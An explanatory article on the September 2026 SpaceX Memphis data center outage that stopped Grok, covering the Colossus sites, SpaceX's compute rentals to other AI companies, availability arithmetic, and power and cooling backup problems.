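# The SpaceX data center outage of September 3, 2026, and its effect on Grok and other AI services

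## The company, its Memphis data centers and the services they run

On the morning of September 3, 2026, a failure at a SpaceX data center in Memphis, Tennessee, took the chatbot Grok offline for about three and a half hours. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that makes Grok, apologized to Grok's users and to unnamed "compute partners", SpaceXAI's term for outside companies that use computing power in its data centers. Two rival chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, also failed that morning, and the main dispute became whether either failure was related to the Memphis outage.

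### From xAI to SpaceXAI

Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, and it released its first model, Grok-1, that November. Grok is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue a piece of writing, which is how it answers questions. People use it through its own apps and inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter. SpaceX estimated in its *S-1/A* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, that about 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features as of March 31, 2026, up from 89 million three months earlier. That count covers people with registered accounts who use a browser or mobile app, and excludes traffic from businesses and developers whose own software sends questions to Grok directly.

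SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, bought xAI in February 2026. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, including $250 billion for xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). On May 6 Musk wrote that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI, as reported in Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). xAI officially changed its name about five months after the acquisition, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). Older permits, lawsuits and news reports therefore use the name xAI, while newer ones use SpaceXAI, and many writers still use both.

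SpaceX listed its shares on the Nasdaq on June 12, 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company raised about $75 billion, then the largest initial public offering in history, and ended its first day worth more than $2 trillion. SpaceX had to describe its AI business in some detail in its filing for the offering, and much of what outsiders know about the Memphis sites comes from that document.

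The filing also shows that the AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, the division accounted for $7.7 billion of SpaceX's roughly $10.1 billion in capital spending, far more than rockets and satellites together. SpaceX could earn some of this back by renting out computing power that Grok did not need, which it began doing on a large scale in May, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*.

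### The sites in and around Memphis

A data center is a building that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. AI data centers do most of their calculation on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple operations at once. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its figures include IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding what the cooling system draws. They also include "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (a GPU that was standard in 2024) that would match the total computing speed of a site's mix of chips.

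Colossus 1 stands on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis, in a former factory of the appliance maker Electrolux. Construction began in April 2024, and by September 2 of that year the building held about 100,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). SpaceX says this first cluster took 122 days, compared with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site, although xAI started with an existing building shell. xAI doubled the number of chips by February 2025 and added 30,000 newer ones that July, for a total of about 230,000. Epoch AI's estimate of the site's power fell from 340 to 268 megawatts in September 2025, while xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers. The estimate returned to 340 megawatts in November and was unchanged in June 2026.

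Colossus 2 is newer and much larger. It is on Tulane Road in Whitehaven, a neighborhood at the southern edge of Memphis, and gets its electricity mainly from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi (Gaffney, 2026, *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*). Land clearing began in February 2025. According to SpaceX's prospectus, the first cluster of about 110,000 chips took 91 days to bring online, and a second of the same size took 64. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first cluster to October 2025 and the second to April 2026.

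SpaceX's prospectus described the next expansion of Colossus 2, by at least 220,000 chips, as still to come. Epoch AI concluded that SpaceX had completed it by June 15, 2026, because the cooling equipment visible at the site could by then support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the turbines about 900. If so, Colossus 2 held around 440,000 GPUs in the summer of 2026. These are equivalent to 1,112,000 H100s, since each of the newer chips has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100.

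In December 2025 xAI bought a former logistics warehouse at 2400 Stateline Road West in Southaven and converted it for GPUs under the name Macrohardrr, according to the *xAI* entry in Baxtel's data center directory. Converge Digest (2026) reported that the warehouse has 810,000 square feet of floor space and that xAI planned to start operations there in February 2026. Musk called it "our third massive data center in the greater Memphis area" in a statement published by Mississippi's Office of Governor Tate Reeves (2026), but in its prospectus, SpaceX treats it as part of Colossus 2. The warehouse is less than half a mile from Colossus 2 and more than eight miles from Colossus 1.

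| Site | Location | First GPUs running | IT power | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Paul R. Lowry Road, Memphis | August 2024 | 340 MW (June 2026) | about 230,000 (June 2026) |
| Colossus 2 | Tulane Road, Memphis | October 2025 | 946 MW (September 2026) | about 440,000 (June 2026) |
| Macrohardrr | Stateline Road West, Southaven | 2026 | part of Colossus 2 in SpaceX's accounts | part of Colossus 2 in SpaceX's accounts |

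The company has also been adding smaller facilities around these sites. *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center* (Hardiman, 2026) reported on July 30 that Musk appeared to acknowledge a new building called Minihard, which Baxtel places on Tulane Road as well. Two more Southaven sites, Gun Range and Spam, were still under construction in the fall.

At 946 megawatts, Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center that Epoch AI was tracking on the day of the outage. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, overtook Colossus 2 on October 19, when the site's estimated capacity rose from 910 to 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). Epoch AI's *data centers* overview now lists Colossus 2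 as the largest again, at 1,246 megawatts.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 megawatts for Colossus 2 in September. SpaceX put the total for its data centers at 1.0 gigawatt as of March 31, 2026, while Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 a week later add up to 830 megawatts. The difference is well within the margin of error. SpaceX also calculates its total differently, by multiplying the number of installed GPUs by the power each one draws at full load.

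SpaceXAI apologized for an outage at "our Memphis compute center" but did not say which one. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was the only user of Colossus 1 from June 2026, while SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor shared Colossus 2. The outage stopped Grok, so it was more likely at Colossus 2, though this evidence is indirect.

### What happens to a question

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the app sends the text to the company's ordinary servers, which check the account and its usage limits and fetch the earlier part of the conversation. These servers pass the question and the conversation to a router, a program that tracks which machines are running each model and picks a group with room for another request.

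The group consists of several GPUs because a large model does not fit on one. A model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. One trillion parameters at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of the model needs at least 13 of these chips, and if one chip fails, that copy usually stops working. The GPUs break the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, run them through all or part of the list, and produce one new token. They add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. The tokens travel back along the same route, so the answer appears on the screen a few words at a time.

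All of this is inference, the running of a finished model to answer requests. Training is the earlier process that sets the model's parameters. GPUs repeatedly run text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust the parameters slightly. The Memphis sites do both. In February 2025 xAI reported training jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at once at Colossus 1, and SpaceX said in its prospectus that it was training Grok-5 at Colossus 2. Engineers save the state of a training run at intervals, so after a power loss they have to restart the run and repeat the work done since the last save. An inference failure is public within seconds, because users are waiting for the answers.

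The route also explains why a chatbot's app can open normally, show the user's old conversations, and then fail on every new question. The page, login and history come from ordinary servers, which need no GPUs and may be in another state, so they can keep working when the models at the last stage fail. SpaceXAI's status page listed the September 3 incident as a "models outage", and Engadget reported that it affected Grok on X as well as the Android and iOS apps. Apps that depend on the same models would be expected to fail together when those models stop.

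The router can also fail, in which case the GPUs may be working but receive no requests. To users, this looks much the same as a data center failure. An OpenAI spokesperson blamed "a routing error" for making ChatGPT unavailable to some users that day, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

### Failover, redundancy and availability

If one group of GPUs stops responding, the router can send that group's requests to another group that holds the same model. This is called failover, and it can also move requests to another site or provider. Failover depends on redundancy, meaning spare power, cooling or computing equipment that takes over when the main equipment fails. Batteries, for example, can power a building until its generators start. Spare pumps and chillers matter nearly as much, because tightly packed GPUs overheat within minutes once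 cooling stops, then slow down or shut off to prevent damage.

Failover between sites is expensive because it requires spare capacity. Suppose a company serves a chatbot from two equal sites, each running at 80% of capacity. If one site fails, demand on the other rises to 160% of its capacity, and most users will see errors or long waits. To survive the loss of either site, both must normally run at 50% or less, leaving half the hardware idle or doing work that the company can interrupt, such as training. The second site must also have the model loaded already. Copying a trillion parameters into GPU memory and checking the result takes time, which is one reason a service can stay down well after power returns.

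Engineers call the share of time a service works its availability. Percentages that look similar allow very different amounts of downtime. The following allowances are based on a 30-day month of 43,200 minutes and a year of 8,760 hours.

| Availability | Failure allowed per 30-day month | Failure allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 432 minutes | 87.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 8.8 hours |
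| 99.99% | 4.3 minutes | 0.9 hours |

The Grok outage lasted three hours and 37 minutes, according to SpaceXAI's incident record, as reported by eWeek. If Grok had worked perfectly for the rest of September, its availability for the month would have been about 99.5%. Those 217 minutes are as much downtime as a 99.9% availability target allows in five months, or a 99.99% target in a little over four years.

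A company's published uptime percentage also depends on what it counts as failure. Anthropic's status page described Claude's problems that morning as "elevated errors for multiple models", meaning some requests failed and others went through. One company might count the whole period as downtime, while another might count it in proportion to the share of requests that failed.

Redundancy can greatly raise availability, provided the spare does not fail along with the original. Suppose two sites each work 99% of the time and either can carry the whole load. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 1% of 1% of the time, and the service is available 99.99% of the time. But if a single fault, such as one in a shared power supply, stops both sites for 0.1% of the time, availability cannot exceed 99.9%, however good the rest of the equipment is. Engineers call such a fault a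 common cause. A customer who pays for two chatbots from different companies faces the same problem if both run in the same building.

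## May to August 2026: SpaceX rents computing power to other AI companies

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, whose Claude competes directly with Grok, had a contract for about half of the GPUs at SpaceX's Memphis sites. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and SpaceX did not need all of its large data center for Grok. Google, Cursor and the startup Reflection also signed up for capacity. Any of these companies could have been among the "compute partners" that SpaceXAI apologized to after the September outage.

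### The Anthropic agreement

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic was struggling to meet demand from software developers. It had capped their use of Claude and moved toward charging by usage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). On May 6 it announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, which it expected to provide more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. The same day it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for most paying subscribers.

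Anthropic planned to use the new capacity for subscribers to Claude Pro and Claude Max, its paid plans for individuals. It also had supply agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Claude did not depend entirely on Memphis. Claude ran on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as Nvidia's.

Verdict reported that the agreement soon grew to include Colossus 2. Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, wrote on X that the company would add GB200s, a newer type of Nvidia chip, at Colossus 2 throughout June. Anthropic intended to use the machines mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

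SpaceX published the price on May 20, in the first public version of its prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. The 35 months at full price come to $43.75 billion, consistent with the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

The June 3 version, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), also lists about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites. About 220,000 were at Colossus 1, which leaves roughly 100,000 at Colossus 2. Anthropic was therefore a customer at both sites and could have lost capacity on September 3 whichever site failed.

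### How long the agreement lasts

The agreement would total $45 billion only if neither company ended it early. According to the May 20 version of the prospectus, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on a blog, either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, with no minimum period.

A week later, Musk wrote on X that "SpaceX has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and called the deal a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice after the 180 days. SpaceX had asked for the short term, he added, because "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. His posts contradicted widespread reports of a three-year deal, as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* noted. The filing did not mention a six-month lease, according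 to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic*.

By June 3 SpaceX had revised the prospectus. Either side could still give 90 days' notice to leave, but only after the first three months. The agreement would therefore last at least about 180 days, which may be what Musk was describing. Taken literally, however, his posts imply a minimum of 270 days, because the 90-day notice would start only after day 180. If the lease began on May 6, the earliest exit would be early November 2026 under the prospectus and the end of January 2027 under Musk's description.

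Under either version, investors could count on much less revenue than the full three years would bring. If Anthropic left in early November, SpaceX would collect $5 billion for July through October, plus the reduced fees for May and June and a few days of November. That is roughly a ninth of the three-year total. If the three months began in May, both companies were already free to give notice when the outage happened.

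### Why SpaceX rented out Colossus 1

SpaceX presented the rentals as a way to earn money from equipment it already owned. In the May prospectus, it described the Anthropic deal as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure", which The Deep Dive quoted. In the June 3 version, SpaceX wrote "a portion of the compute capacity" instead. It added that it had enough capacity to train and run Grok, and that the deal allowed it to move the rented machines back to its own projects if necessary.

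Bloomberg published a less flattering explanation on June 12. Ludlow (2026), in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*, cited anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data center campuses working as a single cluster. Its engineers ran into delays when they connected Colossus 1 to two other sites more than 10 miles away, and aging network equipment made the delays worse. Colossus 1 also had several generations of chips, while SpaceX had built the newer sites more uniformly around Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200. The company decided Colossus 1 would be worth more as a rental. SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

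These problems hurt training because GPUs that train a model together have to stay synchronized. In each training step, every group of GPUs processes its own batch of text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then exchange and average their changes so they all begin the next step with the same model. Normally no group can continue until the slowest one has finished and the exchange is complete.

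Distance adds a small delay to every message. Light takes about 80 millionths of a second to travel 10 miles through glass fiber, far longer than a signal needs to cross a building. A chatbot user would not notice this delay, but it matters more in a training run because the GPUs exchange messages constantly.

An old network can cause much longer delays because it carries less data per second. Suppose two sites are training a model with one trillion parameters, and after each step they must exchange two bytes per parameter, or 2,000 gigabytes. This takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10,000 gigabits per second, and 16 seconds over a link with a tenth of that capacity. If the calculations in each step take 10 seconds, the GPUs on the slower link are idle more than 60% of the time. Engineers can shorten the delay by compressing the data or sending some of it while the GPUs are still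 calculating, but these methods have limits.

Mixing chips of different speeds causes waiting even inside one building. Suppose an H100 and one of the newer chips, which is two and a half times as fast, get equal shares of the work. If the H100 takes 10 seconds, the newer chip finishes in 4 and sits idle for 6. Engineers can give the faster chips larger shares, but they also have to allow for differences in memory and connection speed.

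Inference mostly avoids these problems because a single group of GPUs, usually in one building, can answer a question without help from the others. Only the question and the answer travel in and out, and a page of text is a few kilobytes. A slow group delays only its own users, and the router can send it fewer requests. Colossus 1 was therefore more useful to a company answering many separate questions than to one training a single huge model across several sites. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* linked the mixed chips to Anthropic's use of the site for inference about a month before Bloomberg's report.

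The mixture of chips is well established. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists H100s, H200s and GB200s at Colossus 1, and the first two belong to the generation before Blackwell. The evidence for the connection problems is weaker because it comes from anonymous sources. The reported problems are also hard to reconcile with the June 3 prospectus, in which SpaceX claimed to have deployed the first "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning one whose machines can work together on the same job. A gigawatt was roughly the combined capacity of all its data centers, so the claim seems to require Colossus 1 to be part of the cluster, but Bloomberg's sources said that including it had not worked well.

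xAI had already run very large training jobs at Colossus 1 in early 2025, so the site could train models by itself. Most of the difficulties in Bloomberg's report arose from combining it with the other sites. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* therefore went too far in concluding that SpaceX could not make the facility work for its own models.

Weak demand for Grok may also have encouraged SpaceX to rent out computing power. The Next Web reported that downloads of Grok fell from 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. But downloads count only new installations, and SpaceX estimated that the number of people using Grok's AI features each month rose during the first quarter. The rental income was attractive regardless of demand. At full price, Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, more than twice the AI division's operating loss in 2025.

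### The other customers

In April, SpaceX had already agreed to supply GPU capacity to Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the AI coding tool Cursor, and to work with it on improving existing models, including Grok. SpaceX expected that data on how programmers use Cursor would help it train Grok. It also gained an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. If it ended the option agreement instead, it would owe Anysphere a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred service fees, $10 billion in total.

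In its second-quarter results, SpaceX announced that it had agreed to buy Cursor at that price. It expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Cursor may therefore have been either an outside customer or part of SpaceX on the day of the outage.

Reflection is a startup that develops open-source AI models, which others can download and modify. It got immediate access to GB300s, a more recent Blackwell chip, at Colossus 2, and agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 1, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. Either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. If the agreement runs to the end of 2029, the payments will total about $6.3 billion, according to OODA Loop's *SpaceX signs computing power deal with open-source AI startup Reflection*, which cites CNBC. Reflection was still training its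 models when it signed, so the public would have been much less likely to notice an interruption to its work than a failure of Claude or Grok.

On June 5, Google signed an agreement to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs. It would pay a reduced fee through September while SpaceX added capacity, then $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026). If SpaceX did not deliver all the GPUs by September 30, Google could end the agreement after a one-month grace period or accept fewer GPUs at a lower fee. The Dallas Express reported these terms and added that either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice after December 31.

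According to Wccftech, Google's capacity is mainly at Colossus 2, which is plausible because Anthropic had already taken all of Colossus 1. Google was probably using some machines before September, since Fortune (2026) attributed most of the AI division's second-quarter revenue growth to the agreements with Google and Anthropic.

Google's full price works out to about $8,400 per GPU per month, more than twice the $3,800 that Anthropic pays. Anthropic rents many older chips, which may explain part of the difference. Sean Cray, an analyst at the credit-rating agency Moody's, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX can charge more because it has capacity available immediately.

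The US Defense Department was also discussing a multibillion-dollar deal with SpaceX for computing capacity to train and run AI models, but they had not completed it by late July, according to eWeek's *SpaceX Could Challenge AWS, Microsoft and Google in Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

| Customer | Site | Start | Price | Using the machines on September 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 | May 2026 | $1.25 billion a month | Yes |
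| Cursor | Colossus 2 | Agreement in April 2026 | No monthly price published | Yes, according to Epoch AI |
| Reflection | Colossus 2 | Full price from July 1, 2026 | $150 million a month | Yes |
| Google | Probably Colossus 2 | Full price from October 2026 | $920 million a month | Probably some of them |
| US Defense Department | Unknown | In talks in July 2026 | Billions of dollars in total | No deal as of late July |

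The list may be incomplete. Fortune also reported $6.7 billion in cloud deals for the second half of 2026, and some of that could come from other customers.

The agreements with Anthropic, Google and Reflection are worth more than $80 billion if they run their full terms. SpaceX's second-quarter results listed only $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" for its cloud agreements, probably because customers can leave early. Payments for the full-price months before each customer's first chance to leave total between $11 billion and $14 billion, depending on when Anthropic's initial three months began. This supports Musk's main point about the Anthropic deal, that SpaceX had not committed itself for years.

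### Availability and compensation for outages

None of the published terms described above guarantees a level of availability or compensation for outages. Cloud providers commonly promise availability of, for example, 99.9% and refund part of the bill if they miss it. SpaceX's contracts may contain a similar clause, but its summary of the Anthropic agreement covers only the price, the equipment, the notice period and Anthropic's ownership of its data and models. Google's remedies apply to late delivery, not to outages after a data center opens.

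US securities rules let a company keep an ordinary business contract out of its public filings unless the company depends substantially on it. In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, the commentator capefearadvisors argues that SpaceX does depend substantially on its Anthropic agreement, which is worth about $15 billion a year, compared with SpaceX's total 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion.

In its prospectus, SpaceX warned investors about outages in general terms, listing interruptions at its data centers among the risks that could cause "significant downtime" and seriously harm the business. The prospectus summary includes an average uptime of 99.9% for Starlink satellites but no equivalent figure for the data centers.

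A refund for a short outage would be small compared with the rent. If all of Anthropic's rented GPUs had stopped for the 217 minutes that Grok was down, the rent for that time would have been about $6.3 million, or 0.5% of the monthly bill. SpaceX could lose much more if a customer left. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez in July that the 90-day clause lets SpaceX take its machines back, but also lets customers leave if they find cheaper capacity. Customers could also use it to leave an unreliable data center.

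## Up to September 2026: fast construction and missing backup systems

SpaceX has not disclosed what failed on September 3. *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, an article by Yang (杨) on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributes the outage to construction work that accidentally affected a power line, but cites no source. Anonymous sources told The Information, a technology news site, that SpaceX's data centers in Tennessee and Mississippi had run for months before the outage without backup power or backup cooling. A fault that users of a data center with backups might never have noticed could therefore have stopped Grok.

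### Grid power and gas turbines

xAI filled Colossus 1 with GPUs faster than the local utility could supply electricity. In July 2024, weeks before the first chips started running, the former factory had only 8 megawatts of grid power. The first 100,000 GPUs needed about 150 megawatts, if each used the same 1.5 kilowatts that Epoch AI's later estimate for the site implies. xAI made up the difference with temporary generators. It was still using them in January 2025, while the city utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, arranged a new substation for the first 150 megawatts at xAI's expense, according to Fortune (2025). The utility had not yet decided on a request for another 150.

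xAI originally planned to run Colossus on leased gas turbines without the grid, according to *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026), a summary of a CNBC documentary. The data center's changing load damaged the turbines, so xAI went back to the grid and kept gas units and batteries as backup.

Colossus 2 depended on turbines for longer. As Gaffney explains, the grid could not deliver enough electricity on the company's schedule, so the company installed portable turbines in Southaven. By July 2026 the plant had 69 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts. Musk did not announce a large grid connection for Colossus 2 until November 29, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

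Mississippi allowed the portable turbines to run for up to a year without air permits. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over what it called an unpermitted power plant. By early August SpaceX had agreed to remove all 69 turbines, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI построит четвёртый ЦОД в Мемфисе и избавится от «нелегальных» газовых турбин* (2026).

Musk was also securing more turbines. In July, Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* that a filing with the US Federal Trade Commission showed Musk had bought APR Energy for an estimated $1 billion. The company owns more than a gigawatt of trailer-mounted gas and diesel turbines.

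Colossus 2's turbines had a combined capacity of nearly twice the 946 megawatts that Epoch AI estimated for the computers, although the cooling system also needs power and turbines produce less in hot weather. The turbines averaged about 26 megawatts each, so losing one would have removed 1.4% of the total. But the electricity passes through equipment that many turbines share, such as breakers, transformers and the lines into Tennessee. A fault there could cut power to much of the site even if every turbine was working.

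### Load swings and batteries

The turbine damage probably came from the synchronized steps of AI training. While the GPUs exchange results, they do less work and draw less power, so the whole data center's load falls and rises with every step. Shannon Miller, the founder of the power company Mainspring Energy, said that half the load of a gigawatt data center can switch on and off every few seconds (Malik, 2026, *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*). Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive, said that demand can also exceed a facility's design capacity by as much as 50% for a split second.

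Suppose 100,000 GPUs draw 150 megawatts while they calculate for 10 seconds, then half that while they exchange data for 1.6 seconds. Every 11.6 seconds the load falls by 75 megawatts, about the output of three of the Southaven turbines, and then returns. A gas turbine needs time to change its fuel supply, so it speeds up when the load drops suddenly and slows down when the load returns. Each change strains the shaft and blades and alters their temperature, and after enough repetitions the metal can crack.

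A battery between the turbines and the GPUs can absorb most of these swings in load. Its control system charges it when the load drops and discharges it when the load rises, so the turbines supply a steady average, about 140 megawatts in this example. The battery stores only about 29 kilowatt-hours per exchange, less than an electric car holds, but it must charge at 65 megawatts and repeat the cycle about 7,400 times a day. Operators have sometimes had to replace such batteries within months or even weeks, according to Malik's interviews with the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory firm, and others.

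Some operators instead run useless calculations on the GPUs during the pauses, which keeps the load steady but wastes electricity. Inference usually causes smaller swings, because thousands of requests start and finish at different times.

An anonymous source told Malik that turbines at Colossus in Memphis had developed cracks and that the site had added batteries to reduce the strain. SpaceX did not respond to a request for comment. The account matches the CNBC documentary and the experience of other operators. Andrew Cunningham, head of the hydrogen power company GeoPura, told Malik that turbines had cracked at much smaller data centers in the UK.

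A July satellite image shows that SpaceX had 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are batteries the size of a shipping container, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*. If each stores about 4 megawatt-hours, as a common Megapack model does, they hold roughly 2,900 megawatt-hours in total. That would power the computers at Colossus 2, but not their cooling, for about three hours.

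This does not mean that Colossus 2 had three hours of backup. A battery that smooths the load must stay partly empty to absorb surplus power, and it can replace the turbines only if the wiring and controls are designed for that. It also cannot help if the fault is between the battery and the computers. The Megapacks may have mainly protected the turbines, which would reconcile the satellite image with the reports of missing backup power. Alternatively, SpaceX may have installed them after the period those reports describe.

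### Chillers and rented cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a GPU uses becomes heat. At Colossus 1, liquid removes most of this heat. Fans cool the other parts of each server, such as the memory and power supplies, and push the warm air through a radiator on the back of the rack. Each rack adds almost no heat to the room, so xAI did not need massive air handlers, according to *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* by Supermicro, one of the suppliers. Pipes carry the heat outside, where chillers (large refrigeration machines) or cooling towers release it into the air.

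Chillers take a long time to order and install, so xAI rented many of them. A mobile chiller arrives on a trailer, and workers connect it to the building with hoses and cables. During its initial construction, xAI leased about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, according to *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by the vendor Introl. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 119 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2 by August 22, 2025, less than six months after xAI bought the warehouse. It estimated their total capacity at about 200 megawatts, enough for the first 110,000 GPUs.

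Colossus 2 may have had little spare cooling a year later. The roughly 850 megawatts of cooling visible in June was less than the site's 946 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI forecasts a similar gap for February 2027, with 1,390 megawatts of cooling for about 1,530 megawatts of computers, and expects mobile coolers to fill it. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, so the site could have had some spare capacity. But satellite images show no sign of a reserve large enough to let operators shut down part of the cooling system without turning off computers.

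### How a GPU hall fails and restarts

The following steps apply to large GPU halls in general. They do not reconstruct the September 3 outage, and the calculations show only the rough scale of each effect.

When a hall loses its main power supply, its servers have enough stored energy for a few hundredths of a second, and batteries have to take over within that time. In a conventional data center, the batteries power the servers until diesel generators start, which usually takes less than a minute, so designers often install only five or ten minutes of battery power. Colossus 1 opened with four halls, each with about 25,000 GPUs and drawing around 37 megawatts. Running one hall for five minutes takes about 3 megawatt-hours, while running it for the 217 minutes that Grok was down would take about 134. For outages longer than a few minutes, generators are usually much cheaper than batteries.

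Backup generators can work well. In July 2026, the on-site gas turbines at a Virginia data center stopped for 24 hours, and diesel generators took over, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Neighbors complained about the smoke and noise. If a data center has no generators, or they fail to start, its computers shut off when the batteries run out. If it has no batteries either, the computers stop at once and lose whatever was in their memory.

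A cooling failure gives operators a little more time, and how much depends on the amount of water in the pipes. Each second, the water's temperature rises by the heat entering it, in watts, divided by the product of its mass in kilograms and 4,186, the number of joules needed to warm one kilogram by one degree Celsius. A rack of 72 newer GPUs produces about 155 kilowatts, based on Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2. If the chillers stop but the pumps continue, and there are 500 kilograms of water for each rack, the water warms by about 4.4 degrees a minute, or 20 degrees in four and a half minutes.

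If the pumps stop too, only the liquid inside the rack can absorb the heat. With 30 kilograms of liquid, the same 20-degree rise takes 16 seconds. The metal parts and the GPUs' automatic slowdown delay this slightly, but without cooling the GPUs soon shut off.

A power failure often causes a cooling failure. Many data centers have backup batteries for the computers but not for the chillers, which use too much electricity. After even a brief interruption, a chiller may need several minutes to restart and reach full output. The computers keep producing heat during that time, so the hall can overheat even after power returns.

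Restarting takes much longer than shutting down, because operators have to do most of the work in order:

1. Technicians find the fault, disconnect the damaged part and check that they can safely turn the power back on.
2. They start the pumps and chillers and wait for the water to reach its normal temperature.
3. They switch on the racks in groups. Turning on hundreds of megawatts at once could overload the equipment or stall the turbines. If operators add 25 megawatts every five minutes, 946 megawatts takes a little over three hours.
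4. The network and storage systems start, followed by the servers, which test their hardware. Colossus 2 has GPUs for roughly 6,100 racks of 72, so if 1% do not restart properly, technicians have about 60 racks to repair or bypass.
5. The servers load the models, and the router gradually sends them requests. It has to limit the traffic at first, because many users will have been trying again and again.

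Operators can restore a chatbot before the whole site is running by first restarting the machines that serve it. Training takes longer to resume because it needs many thousands of GPUs to work together. Suppose 100,000 GPUs are idle for three hours and lose the half hour of progress since the last save. Those 350,000 GPU-hours would be worth about $1.8 million at the $3,800 a month Anthropic pays for each GPU.

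### Reports of missing backup

Grace Kay's first article on these problems, The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*, appeared around the beginning of September. According to a summary by Shopifreaks, *SpaceX replaces AI data center leaders with rocket executives after reliability problems* (2026), the article's sources said that the sites in Tennessee and Mississippi had gone months without backup cooling or power systems after a rushed build, which increased the risk of an outage. The summary came out on September 3 and does not mention that day's outage, so the outage probably did not influence the sources' account of the earlier problems.

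About a week later, The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* gave more detail. According to Yang's summary, the first two data centers, presumably Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, opened with only a fraction of the redundancy at other large cloud companies. A single equipment failure could stop a whole cluster. Frequent power cuts in the early months forced AI researchers to put projects aside for hours and erased some of their training progress.

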